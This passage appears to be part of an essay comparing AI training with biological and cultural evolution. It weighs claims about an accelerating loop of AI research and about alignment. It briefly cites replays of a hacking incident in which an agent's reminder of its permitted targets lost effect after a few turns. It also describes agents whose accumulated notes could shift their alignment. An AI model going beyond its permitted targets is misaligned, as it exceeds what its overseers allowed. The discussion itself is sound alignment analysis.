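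A factor of 1.7 is far smaller than Pope's 100,000, or even the 200 that comes from counting bits, but it matters more whether each improvement speeds up the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes when AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating with the same computing power. Suppose that one unit of improvement speeds up research enough to produce ρ further units, which produce ρ² more, and so on. If ρ is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of 0.5 only doubles the original gain. If ρ is above 1, each round is larger than the last until something else runs short. The model of cultural knowledge has the same threshold. Davidson regards the METR findings as strong evidence for earlier automation and moderate evidence for an accelerating loop. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is skeptical.

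### The two claims under each mapping

If the weights correspond to the genome, the inner loop is what a model learns in context, and developers have not yet removed the loss of learning that Pope thinks held animals back. The human precedent then gives some support to a jump in capabilities once agents learn well from experience and keep what they learn. The size of the jump depends on how much useful learning is now lost when conversations end, which nobody has measured. Such an agent would keep its trained weights, including its concepts of honesty and harm, but these would be only its starting point, and months of notes could affect its alignment more. In Anthropic's replays of the hacking incident, a reminder of the permitted targets had much less effect after only three turns.

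If the code corresponds to the genome, training corresponds to a lifetime, and every copy of the model keeps what training produced. Pope's objection to the capability claim is strongest under this mapping, because developers already preserve the kind of learning that a human loses at death. Byrnes's argument still holds, since autonomous learning would let a system go on improving after the human data ran out. AI research changes the code itself, whereas humans reached the moon without rewriting their genomes, so measurements such as METR's are a better guide to the speed of AI research than prehistory is. The alignment claim also has less support under this mapping, because developers can write rewards that use concepts and can stop a run that goes wrong.

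If training does the work of both evolution and learning, a language model starts with the written products of thousands of years of culture. It has in effect inherited the human jump in capability, and another jump would have to come from discoveries beyond its text, where selection is hardest. The text also describes what people value, so a model is less likely to lack the right concept than Ev's humans, who never learned what Ev valued. But this does little to settle which of its many concepts will guide the model once it begins to generate its own ideas, and that part of Soares's alignment claim doesn't depend on genome size.
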